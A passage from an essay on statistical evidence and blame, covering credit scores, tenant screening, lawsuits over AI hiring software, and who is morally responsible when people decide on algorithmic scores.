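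Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* makes a related point with a case devised by Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard, 24 of them kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. If the state prosecutes a prisoner picked at random, the risk of convicting an innocent man is 4 percent. Shaviro observes that eyewitness testimony also carries a risk of error, though a less obvious one, and that this difference can't support much of a moral distinction. Convicting all 25 prisoners would punish exactly one innocent man, and convicting 25 people on testimony that is right 96 percent of the time would also punish one innocent person on average.

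Callen, in *Cognitive Science and the Sufficiency of "Sufficiency of the Evidence" Tests*, goes further and says that the idea of "bare" statistical evidence makes no sense. The claim has some merit, because the traffic figure points to the Blue Bus Company only if we assume that its drivers are about as likely to swerve as the Grey Bus Company's. A juror who questions that assumption is no longer relying on the figure alone.

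These replies succeed against anyone who wants to ban generalisations, because no one could reason without them. They do not refute Thomson's requirement of a causal connection, although her opponents can fairly ask why that connection should matter if errors are equally frequent without it.

One argument against blaming people on statistics alone is that it weakens their incentive to follow the law. Geddes describes a concert at which 99 percent of the audience got in without paying. If the state prosecutes everyone there because they probably have no ticket, the person who bought a ticket gains nothing by having done so. And if courts made the company with the most vehicles pay for every accident involving an unidentified vehicle, its rivals would have less reason to drive safely. Individual evidence avoids this problem because it depends on what a particular person did.

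The incentive argument applies to some scores more than others. A borrower can usually improve her credit score by paying on time, but a person's conduct can't change an entry for parental neglect. Dancy argues that punishment should respond to choices people make when they have the knowledge and resources to choose differently, and that the variables that can affect punitive decisions should therefore be limited.

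Schauer's point also supports credit scores less than it supports fraud scores. He shows that statistics can be good evidence that someone did something, but Ruth agrees that she missed the payments. She disputes what missing them shows about her, and an estimate of future default is not evidence about that.

### Pricing a risk and punishing a person

A lender may reply that none of this concerns it, because it is pricing risk, not blaming anyone. On this view, Ruth's score of 61 is like a high insurance premium on a house beside a river, which implies nothing about the owner's morals.

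A lender can reasonably reply that it doesn't need a score to show blame, which a score cannot do. But it must then stop describing refused applicants as irresponsible and admit that it turns some people away because of bad luck. It must also answer objections unrelated to blame. American regulators and state attorneys general, for example, have long opposed counting medical debt in credit scores, an objection Kiviat classes as noncomparative. They think an unpaid hospital bill is the wrong reason to refuse someone a flat, even if it helps predict unpaid rent.

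A criminal sentence is supposed to be deserved. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) therefore argues that risk scores should play no part in justifying punishment. She defends negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty and never more than they deserve. A prediction concerns crimes the person has not committed, so it cannot add to the punishment they deserve.

Some people who care about treating people as individuals draw a less strict line. As Sabera reports, the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson allows statistical evidence if it takes proper account of the choices a person has made and leaves room for him to choose differently in future. Renée Jorgensen would permit predictions in criminal law if people can control the factors used, if those factors are clear enough for citizens to criticise, and if the benefits to anyone who bears an extra burden outweigh it.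 Sabera replies that control is hard to establish. The questionnaire for COMPAS, a risk tool that many American courts use, includes a question about how often a defendant feels discouraged, and that may depend a good deal on where he grew up.

The hardest objection to Sabera is preventive detention. Many legal systems sometimes lock people up because they are dangerous, and this is much like imprisoning them as punishment, whatever the law calls it. She answers that a person's own highly suspicious actions can justify detention in rare cases, since posing a grave threat can be "a form of desert". That seems to stretch the meaning of "desert". If being dangerous is enough to deserve confinement, a defender of risk scores will say that the scores measure dangerousness. Her argument is stronger where the preparations are already a crime, as they often are for armed robbery, because the court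 then punishes something the person did.

In practice judges consider both what defendants deserve and how dangerous they are, and a score may alter the balance between the two. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked judges to sentence a defendant in a written case, describing him to some as relatively poor and to others as relatively well off. Some of the judges also received a risk assessment. Judges without the assessment were less likely to send the poor defendant to prison than the well-off one, while judges who received it were more likely to.

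The judges plausibly first saw poverty as a hardship that made the man less blameworthy, then came to see it as a sign that he would offend again because of the assessment. The sentences they gave fit this reading but don't show what they were thinking, and real hearings contain far more than a written case. Still, the assessment apparently reversed the effect of a fact the judges already had, which is a problem for the idea that a score merely adds a fact about risk without changing a judge's view of blame.

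### What stories hide

A story can also fail to show that someone is to blame, and its failures are harder to notice than a score's. So even if scores leave out what blame depends on, it doesn't follow that decision-makers should rely on stories instead.

How we judge someone's story depends on where it begins. Kiviat mentions Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, whom we judge differently if his story begins with the theft of a loaf than if it begins with what drove him to steal it, though both versions may be true. Similarly, a bank that hears about Ruth's hospital stay might judge her differently if her story began a year earlier, with a holiday that used up her savings.

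Listeners also add to what they hear. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors arrange evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it best. According to Niedermeier's summary of their work, jurors filled their stories with a good deal of information that the evidence only implied, and the order of the evidence, which has nothing to do with guilt, affected their verdicts.

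Ronald Allen, a legal scholar, approves of jurors' habits and proposes that civil courts find for whichever side tells the more plausible story. He adds that this reduces errors only if the more plausible stories tend to be the accurate ones. Heller (2006) argues in *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* that this condition often fails. Jurors routinely give too much weight to confessions and eyewitnesses and too little to fingerprints and DNA, which are normally more reliable. Heller's explanation resembles the one for the bus cases. Jurors acquit when they can imagine how the defendant might be innocent, which is usually easier when the evidence is a fingerprint than when a witness identifies him.

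Stories also make unequal treatment hard to see. The United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s to make sentences for similar crimes more uniform. The guidelines treated each defendant as a case, classified by offence and criminal record. Lawyers and judges have resisted this ever since by describing where a defendant came from and how he has changed. Each account may be a good reason for leniency. But if a judge sympathises most with people whose lives resemble his own, as some of the employers did, he will not discover this by listening carefully to the next defendant.

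Suppose Ruth's bank lets applicants explain missed payments, and over a year 40 applicants from each of two districts say illness was the reason. The loan officers accept 30 of the explanations from the richer district and 15 from the poorer one. Every file contains a sensible note on why the applicant was or was not convincing. The difference might have an innocent cause, but nobody would know to look for one until someone had put all 80 applicants into a table.

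## Does the evidence from credit and hiring hold for AI systems in use?

The employers in Kiviat's 57 interviews read credit reports themselves and could phone the candidate. Many organisations now use software for the first reading, and Kiviat's findings may not apply there. Tenant screening is the closest comparison. Landlords consult much the same records, chiefly credit reports, criminal records and eviction histories, but some review them by hand while others use software.

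### Exceptions written in advance

In *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Barbara Kiviat, the legal scholar Sara Sternberg Greene and the sociologist Hesu Yoon compare these two groups of landlords. They interviewed 88 people involved in letting decisions in and around Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, according to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They selected some interviewees at random from rental websites and sought out others who are harder to reach, including small owner-operators and senior executives.

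Both groups made exceptions for people with bad records, since a landlord who insists on a clean record may be left with an empty flat, and their grounds for doing so were similar. Ari Waldman, reviewing the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that landlords overlooked a blemish more easily if they thought the applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something irrelevant to being a tenant. One respondent disapproved of drunk driving but couldn't see how it affected life in the building.

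Small and large landlords made exceptions at different stages. A small landlord who sees a repossessed car on an applicant's report may call the applicant and ask what happened. A large landlord works with a screening company before anyone applies to decide which problems the software should ignore. Kiviat calls these "systematic exceptions" because each covers a whole category of people.

A large landlord could build in an exception for a blemish on an applicant's record only if the blemish met two conditions. The first was that a familiar story excused it. Executives had no applicant to question, so they imagined one, such as a student overwhelmed by the debt that paid for her education. Medical debt has a familiar story because even a wealthy American family can fall into debt when someone gets sick. These stories change over time. Landlords became more lenient about foreclosures after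 the 2008 financial crisis, once many people blamed foreclosures on predatory lending.

The second condition was that the software could separate the excusable entries from the rest. Medical debt often meets this condition too, but evictions did not. The large landlords could imagine a blameless tenant with an eviction on file, but they could not excuse her without also excusing the worst tenants, so they excused nobody. Karpinski's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (2025) describes a similar problem with CrimSAFE, a program that filters criminal records. Its categories are so broad that a landlord who wants to keep out vandals must also keep out people involved in traffic accidents.

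A landlord might refuse a group of mostly blameless applicants because the losses on the rest would exceed the profit. In a hypothetical case, 100 applicants have an eviction on file, 60 through no fault of their own and 40 because they wrecked the flat. The landlord earns 1,000 dollars on each of the 60 and loses 3,000 on each of the 40. Accepting everyone would lose 60,000 dollars, so software that cannot tell the two groups apart should refuse all 100. A landlord who phones the applicants and judges correctly four times in five would accept 48 of the blameless tenants and 8 of the others, making 24,000 dollars before the cost of the calls.

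Ruth would probably fail the second condition. Illness is one of the most familiar excuses, but her file contains three late instalments on an ordinary debt and no hospital bill. The employer who excused only debts labelled as medical would have turned her away for the same reason. She would do better with a landlord who phoned her and believed her explanation. The study found that landlords who looked at the whole applicant were more willing to forgive even serious criminal records when the explanation persuaded them.

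Unlike a phone call, a built-in exception helps every applicant with the right entry, including those who explain themselves badly, and nobody has to disclose an illness to a stranger. But executives write exceptions for the misfortunes they have heard of, and Waldman worries that these will tend to be the misfortunes of people like themselves. The exception also covers people whose circumstances don't justify it, such as someone who could easily have paid the hospital and didn't bother.

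The study relies on what landlords said about their own decisions, and large landlords differ from small ones in more than their software. *Getting to Home* (Greene et al., 2024), a companion article, links differences in how landlords treat bad records to the size and structure of the landlord's organisation. A big company with a legal department might well prefer fixed rules even if its staff read every file by hand.

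A bigger limit here is that the landlords' algorithms were "rules-based", according to the abstract published by New York University's Furman Center. People had written the rules, so people could write exceptions to them. A model trained on the records of past tenants has no list of exceptions to edit. It would weight medical debt by how well it predicted unpaid rent, regardless of whether the debt was excusable. An executive who wanted to spare people with medical debt would have to remove it from the data, and even then the model might infer some of it from other entries. Kiviat's two conditions therefore apply most directly to software whose rules somebody can read and change.

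### Two lawsuits about hiring software

Hiring software is a harder test because it often scores people nobody at the company has met. Two American lawsuits have made public some details of how it works, but neither court has decided whether its use was unlawful.

Derek Mobley says that employers using tools from the software company Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs, several times within hours of his application, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He sued in 2023, and he and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. The case concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

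Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage, intentionally or not, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. She also let the plaintiffs argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* says she ruled that Workday was an agent, but Seyfarth's account better fits the early stage of the case.

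In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" to win this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a class action that could cover millions. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and break up the group pursuing the age claim. She is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). At the end of 2026 the case remains undecided.

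The second suit, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, began in January 2026. Two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold gathered data about them without their knowledge and scored their likelihood of success in a job from 0 to 5. They argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law that gives people rights over their credit files. If so, Eightfold should have told them about the report and let them dispute it.

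Eightfold denies collecting data in secret and says it works with what candidates choose to share and what employers supply. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants. The two sides finished their written arguments on 9 July, and the judge cancelled the hearing to decide from those arguments alone. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that there was no ruling by early October, and no later one has come to light.

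Mobley and Kistler allege different wrongs. Mobley's complaint is comparative in Feinberg's sense, because he could win by showing that the tools unlawfully disadvantage some groups, even if no one explained any of his 100 rejections. Kistler objects that a company judged her in secret, so she could win even if Eightfold's scores treated every group alike.

### What reaches the recruiter

An employer with a credit report could guess at events from its entries, but a recruiter who sees a score of 2.5 out of 5 has much less to interpret. The applicant's résumé is usually still available, so the recruiter can look for an explanation of the score, as the lenders in Moulton's study did. That is harder for the recruiter, who has several hundred other files, than it was for those lenders, who often had the applicant in front of them.

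Some evidence from housing suggests that many people would accept the number. So (2022), in *Housing Policy Debate*, found that the risk assessments and scores in tenant screening reports influenced landlords, who on average tended towards automation bias, meaning that they relied too readily on what the system presented. Recruiters may behave differently, and some landlords may have been sceptical, but the finding gives some reason to expect less storytelling when a report includes a score.

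Whether a person reads an application depends on how the employer uses the software. The complaint against Eightfold alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates before a person looks at them, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers stay in control. Both statements could be true of the same kind of product. Suppose software ranks 400 applications and a recruiter reads from the top until she has five good candidates, which happens at number 40. She made every decision herself and never decided to reject the remaining 360 applicants, but nobody read their applications.

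In that example, the cut-off is wherever the recruiter happened to stop. If a few more strong candidates had applied, she might have stopped at number 30, and the person at number 35 would have lost their chance with the same application. Kiviat's findings about how employers interpret a bad record may still apply to the first 40 applicants, but they cannot apply to the 360 whose applications the recruiter never read, because they describe what people do while reading.

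The number of applications is also a reason employers want some kind of automatic sorting. Workday says it processed almost one million a day in 2024. Spending one minute on each would take about 16,700 hours, or a full working day for some 2,100 people, though that work is spread across thousands of employers, not all of whom use the AI tools.

Credit checks, by contrast, usually come near the end of hiring. Employers typically run background checks after a conditional offer, according to Mondaq's piece on adverse-action notices. By then the employer has chosen one candidate and would have to start again if that person dropped out, so a ten-minute call might save the appointment. Ten-minute calls to 300 applicants at the start would take 50 hours, and nearly all of them would fail to get the job anyway.

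The stage at which the employers in Kiviat's study saw the report probably had a lot to do with their patience. Her findings should hold for background checks, which employers still do in much the same way, but they are a poor guide to the first screening, which now eliminates most applicants.

### What the applicant can say

American law entitles a job candidate to a copy of a background report and a chance to respond before an employer makes a final decision based on it. Candidates screened by an algorithm usually get neither. Kistler complained to the *New York Times* that she got no feedback and so "can't address the issues".

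An applicant can explain herself in a covering letter but, as Kiviat found of candidates with bad credit, she has to know what to mention. This was hard even when candidates could order their own credit report and see what an employer would see. An applicant who doesn't know whether a score exists, or what lowered it, has to guess which part of her life needs explaining. The problem Kiviat found should therefore also arise in AI screening, and be more serious there.

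Software may make it practical to let every applicant submit an explanation. A language model could read 300 of them in less time than a recruiter needs for a few phone calls. The model might still accept some people's explanations more readily than others', but a researcher could test for this by giving it the same story with different names and districts, which is difficult to do with a hiring manager on the phone.

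An applicant may also want to dispute wrong data, if she learns of it. Tenant screening companies have often confused people with similar names. *AI + Tenant Screening* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) cites research that identified hundreds of federal lawsuits over reports that gave applicants someone else's criminal record, eviction, credit report or debts. Those applicants could sue partly because the reports contained definite statements that they could prove false. For example, someone whose report lists an eviction in a city where she has never lived knows what to dispute.

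A fit score contains no such statement. An applicant who scores 2 out of 5 because the software misread her employment dates has no written reason to dispute, and she may never see the score. In the Workday case, the parties dispute even whether the AI tools were used on most of the applicants. To belong to the age-discrimination group, a person must show that the tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened her, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, with the 112 employers that had turned on one of the tools as with nearly 500 that had not.

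Workday offers that as a reason to break up the group. It may be a good legal argument, but it also suggests that applicants can't tell from the outcome whether software was involved. Fetch makes the problem worse, because the people it fails to suggest for a vacancy never applied for it and receive no refusal. Lawsuits over employers' use of such tools have been rare so far. Experts quoted in *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*, a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama, think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use them. We should therefore expect errors in AI screening to surface less often than errors in credit or tenant reports, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence that the tools work well.

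Employers seldom learn of their mistakes either. A company finds out when someone it hired does badly, but it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Employers using AI systems have this problem just as those who read credit reports did.

### Whether the number has earned its place

The employers Kiviat studied may have wanted stories only because they lacked a reliable number. Hiring software supplies a number, but whether that number is reliable depends on what the software learned to predict. The two lawsuits have not yet resolved this for either company.

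The plaintiffs in the Workday case contend that the company's tools rely on historical hiring data, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If so, a high score may mean only that employers used to hire people like this applicant. Suppose managers hired 60 of every 100 applicants who had played lacrosse at university and 20 of every 100 who had not, and that the two groups did equally good work. A model trained on those decisions would rate the lacrosse players three times as likely to be hired. It would predict the managers' choices very well, but the lacrosse players' higher scores would not predict better work.

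Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias. Such tests are useful, but they don't show whether a tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would treat all groups equally even though it couldn't predict who would do the job well.

Employers may thus stop looking for stories before anyone has shown that the stories are no longer needed. Credit reports looked incomplete, which prompted employers to ask questions. A score between 0 and 5 looks like a finished analysis, and a busy recruiter has little reason to wonder whether anyone compared it with how people later performed.

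These products should not all be treated alike. Workday says that two different companies built its three tools and trained them on different data, that each customer turns them on and configures them, and that most customers never used the skills match. Workday has an interest in saying so, because the judge may refuse a class action if the plaintiffs' experiences differ too much. But such differences would also limit what researchers can conclude. A study that validated Spotlight for hiring nurses at one hospital would provide little evidence about Fetch, or about Spotlight at a bank.

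Kiviat's survey on fair data should apply to AI systems more readily than her interviews, because whether it is fair to use a type of data for a given purpose doesn't obviously depend on whether a clerk or a neural network does the calculation. Applying the answers is difficult, however. Respondents rated types of data from a list, and software that works from the full text of a résumé may not have a list that people could rate.

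Some hiring software describes an applicant's character as well as giving a score. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that Eightfold's system assembles profiles that describe traits such as teamwork or introversion and predict future jobs. The employers in Kiviat's study drew such conclusions themselves and often disagreed, so a candidate whom one employer misread could try the next. With a profile, every recruiter sees the same description. That is fairer if the description is right, but if it is wrong, the mistake may follow the applicant to other employers that use the same software.

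The argument that a score cannot show blame applies equally to these profiles. A language model could expand a word such as "unreliable" into a fluent paragraph of reasons, but if it had only Ruth's file to work from, it would have no information about her stay in hospital.

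## Who is responsible when a person decides on a score?

Many organisations let a person make the final decision. Suppose a loan officer named Paul does this at Ruth's bank. He sees her score of 61 beside the cut-off of 65 and is allowed to lend to her anyway, but he refuses. A month later the bank learns about the hospital stay and concludes that it should have made the loan. Paul signed the refusal letter, but whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have done and what he could have known.

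### What Paul controlled and what he knew

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they act freely and understand what they are doing. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) trace these two conditions, control and knowledge, to Aristotle in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) illustrate the knowledge condition with a woman who flips a switch to turn on the light and, through an unlucky coincidence, also electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, because she was in no position to know about it.

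A bare score can weaken both conditions for Paul. The bank's software accepts either answer from him, so in one sense he has full control. But he may have only four minutes for each file, have to write a paragraph whenever he departs from the score, and have a manager who counts his departures. If so, he is less free than his job description implies. He also can't tell which departures would be wise, so being able to choose either answer gives him little control.

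Paul knows that he is refusing an applicant who scored 61, but not that he is refusing her over payments she missed while in hospital. If the formula had instead marked her down for living in a district where most people share her ethnic origin, he would have seen the same 61 and might have discriminated against her without knowing it.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If there was a note about the hospital stay in the file and Paul didn't open it, he is to blame for not knowing, and so indirectly for the refusal. His responsibility is less clear if he read everything the bank gave him.

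### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning while in use can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his reasoning, the makers and users of such a machine cannot predict its behaviour or fully control it, so none of them meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

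Baum and colleagues explain why people higher up, such as the developer or the manager who bought the system, may not be responsible. Many people contribute to a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the harm. Developers often can't test for bias against gay applicants, for example, because their data doesn't record sexual orientation. Even the fairest system anyone could build might treat a few people unfairly, and its makers would have done nothing wrong by building it.

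They still want someone to be responsible, partly because people who expect blame take more care. They also think that justice to the victim requires it. A woman whom a hiring system rejects because of her race and sex, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, can reasonably want somebody to admit the wrong and apologise.

Matthias's argument hardly applies to an ordinary credit score. The formula stays the same until analysts refit it, and they can work out exactly how Ruth got 61. Paul doesn't know because the bank shows him only the total. Somebody chose that screen and could easily have foreseen that officers would refuse people without knowing why. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whose view Lima and colleagues report, thinks that responsibility gaps come only from human decisions about what to build and use. That is convincing for Ruth's bank but less so for an employer that buys hiring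 software it can't inspect, though the employer did choose to buy it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, which she calls a moral crumple zone. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control. This shields the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator on board who was supposed to step in during emergencies. Baum and colleagues call that operator the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Paul is in a similar position, because the bank can truthfully tell Ruth that a human made the decision.

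### Reasons to weigh

Baum and colleagues nonetheless think that a human decision-maker is often the best way to close the gap, since anyone who could have rejected a recommendation is easy to find and can plausibly answer for following it. They also require that the decision-maker have access to the system's reasons, which should prevent the crumple zones that this arrangement otherwise seems likely to create.

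Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who is filling an important post. He places an applicant called April in his top three because she has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The software ranks her in the top ten but not the top three, and gives no reason. A trustworthy organisation has certified the software, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults. It may be biased against April, who is a Black woman, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

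Herbert can't tell these possibilities apart, so his choice is arbitrary whichever ranking he follows. He doesn't know whether dropping April would wrong her or whether keeping her would harm his company. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision. They also think this undermines the point of using the software, because he doesn't need it when its ranking matches his own and can't use it responsibly when the rankings differ and he is unsure.

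If Herbert had the software's reasons, he could find out why he disagrees with it. He may have a fact wrong, for instance if April has less experience than he thought. Or he may accept the same facts and weigh them differently. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software counts the bribe against April, while Herbert, a man of low moral character, likes the idea of hiring someone from a rich and well-connected family. He can still decide against the software, but once he has its reasons he knows what he is doing, and others can fairly blame him for it.

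Paul would benefit in the same way. Suppose Ruth has told him about the hospital stay, and he learns that the three missed payments lowered her score from 70 to 61. He can then see that her illness is relevant to the entries that caused her application to fail. If a short credit history had lowered her score by those points instead, the illness would give him no reason to depart from the score. The explanation can be brief, but it has to name what actually lowered the score, because a plausible but false explanation would mislead Paul about his own decision.

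Parts of this argument need qualifying. When the software agrees with Herbert, he has more reason to trust his judgment, since two independent judgments that coincide are more likely to be right than either alone. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than the argument implies. We blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend because he went ahead without knowing whether a car was coming. Herbert likewise knows that he may be wronging April.

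Before deciding whether to rely on the ranking, Herbert can usually try other things, such as interviewing April, asking the supplier what the ranking is based on, or telling his employer that he won't use rankings he can't check. If he does none of these, he seems to deserve some blame, even though one could argue that he, unlike the driver, had no safe option.

### Trusting a tested instrument

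People often responsibly rely on things they don't understand. A nurse may not know how a digital thermometer works, but nobody thinks this makes her less responsible for how she acts on the reading. She trusts the thermometer because other people have tested it, and Paul could give the same reason for trusting a tested credit score.

Baum and colleagues concede that a good track record sometimes settles a disagreement between the person and the system. But they argue that the two often have equally good records, and that for a task such as finding the best applicant, it can be hard to tell which of them succeeded.

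The record must also cover cases like the one Paul is deciding. In an invented example, a bank reviews 1,000 loans and finds that its officers and the score disagreed about 100 of them. The score was right about 70 of those. In 20 of the 100 cases, the officer knew something that the score had no field for, such as an illness, and the officer was right in 15 of them. Officers who trusted themselves in those 20 cases and the score in the other 80 would have been right 80 times, compared with 70 if they had always followed the score. To do this, Paul needs to know what the score leaves out. He could learn that from a list of its inputs, without an explanation of how they produced the 61.

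The thermometer comparison is also limited because a temperature of 39 degrees doesn't settle how to treat the patient, whereas a score printed beside a cut-off nearly settles the decision. Testing how well the score predicts doesn't justify the cut-off, and it reveals discrimination only if someone checks for it. So Paul can responsibly rely on the score for the prediction, but he still has to answer for how he uses it.

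### Accurate and still careless

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, illustrate this point with a mortgage system that predicts defaults very well and gives the same decision to everyone with the same credit risk, regardless of race or sex. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could find no affordable childcare. Another presents the same risk but never faced such an obstacle. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think it is unjust for the system to treat them alike, because this ignores how unfair social conditions affected the mother's record.

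Concluding how someone ought to be treated purely from an algorithm's output has been called "doxastic negligence" (carelessness in forming beliefs). An official can be negligent in this way even if the conclusion is correct. A prediction of high risk doesn't determine what a lender should do, though "computer says no" is a convenient way to avoid responsibility. The lender should ask what else it could offer, such as a different rate, and how badly a refusal would hurt this applicant. An official who doesn't know how far injustice has held someone back should give that person the benefit of the doubt while finding out more.

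This requires more of Paul than Herbert's case does. He would learn only which entries lowered the score, even from a complete explanation, and he would still have to consider how those entries came about. Readers who don't think a lender should make up for injustices it didn't cause will reject part of this, but they can still accept that Paul should think before he acts on a score.

One objection is that so much caution would halt lending. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that large-scale injustice matters far more than speed, and that caution doesn't require inaction. A lender could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups, or treat its refusals as open to revision. That answers part of the objection, but approving more loans also has costs, some of which fall on borrowers who can't repay. If Paul has four minutes per file, he can't do what they ask, and the duty falls on whoever decides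 how much time he gets.

### Whom people blame

People may assign blame without applying the philosophers' conditions. To study how people assign it, Lima and colleagues ran two experiments about a court in Broward County, Florida. They used the COMPAS risk scores of 100 real defendants, converting scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and 6 to 10 into "deny bail". Each participant read eight short cases, each stating the decision and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

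In the first experiment, 200 people rated an adviser, either an AI program or a human judge, whose advice the deciding judge always followed. In the second, 194 people rated the decision-maker, again either a program or a human. They used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that, for example, the adviser should take the blame, compensate those harmed or justify the advice.

Participants blamed programs and humans to a similar degree. They rated humans more than 0.2 points higher on the responsibility that comes with a job, such as having the authority and skills to do it. For both programs and humans, participants agreed most with the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision.

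So people may blame a program that most philosophers think can't deserve blame and that has no money to pay compensation. However, blame and liability got the lowest ratings, and finding no difference doesn't prove there is none. The participants were also younger, better educated and considerably more liberal than Americans in general. A bigger limit for Paul's case is that participants in the first experiment never rated the judge who followed the advice, so the results don't show whether following a program protects the follower from blame.

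### Cover for Kentucky's judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges in Kentucky acted as if a score shifted some responsibility away from them. The state has used formulas to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In 2011 the formula added points for things like missed court dates. A score of 0 to 5 meant a low risk of rearrest or failure to appear, 6 to 13 a moderate risk, and 14 to 24 a high risk. A court employee described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money for release.

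In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as a comparison group. Before the law, judges asked for no money in only 32 percent of cases, although about 90 percent were low or moderate risk. Afterwards, such lenient decisions rose by about half in the low and moderate groups. Part of this rise may have come from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, which she estimates they were already doing in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants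 near the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had previously been lenient with 30 out of 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 39 to 42.

Since most judges already knew the risk level, they learned little about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to the judges, because they could share the blame with the legislature. In a simplified version of her model, a judge considers public anger over a released defendant's new crime ten times as bad as jailing someone. That judge will jail anyone whose risk exceeds 10 percent. If the recommendation halves the anger that the judge expects, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The judge will then release a defendant with a 15 percent risk, even though the estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

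In the bail experiments, participants assigned more blame when the defendant got bail than when he didn't, which gives some support to one assumption in this model. But Albright did not measure how much blame Kentucky's judges expected or received. She infers the mechanism from their decisions and from anecdotes, such as reports of New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature recommended, or taken the law as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. In an abstract on her employer's website, Albright describes the mechanism more cautiously as "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include more than blame.

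*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. This suggests that judges respond to the prospect of blame, but it doesn't show that they wanted the algorithm as cover. A judge who only wanted to look tough would also have detained more high-risk defendants.

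Spreading the blame in this way can be reasonable. Kentucky's legislature made its recommendation in a public law, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. The blame for refusing Ruth might well belong to the manager who chose the cut-off of 65 rather than to Paul. It becomes a problem if the bank then blames the company that built the score, and that company replies that its customers make their own decisions.

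### When the explanation points at Ruth

Blame could also move to Ruth. The bank might write to her, "You would have got the loan if you had not missed three payments." Supporters of such counterfactual explanations hope they will help applicants understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Lima and colleagues warn that if an explanation makes it look as though Ruth controlled the outcome, people may hold her responsible for it. The bank also decides which explanation to send, so it can pick one that emphasises her part and leaves out its own.

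The applicant often has no such control. Someone who learns that she lacks collateral can't do much with the information. Even an applicant who can pay her bills on time controls only what goes into her file, while the bank decides which entries count and where the cut-off lies. Lima and colleagues similarly worry that explanations meant to help applicants prove discrimination leave the work of proving it to people who neither control nor understand the system.

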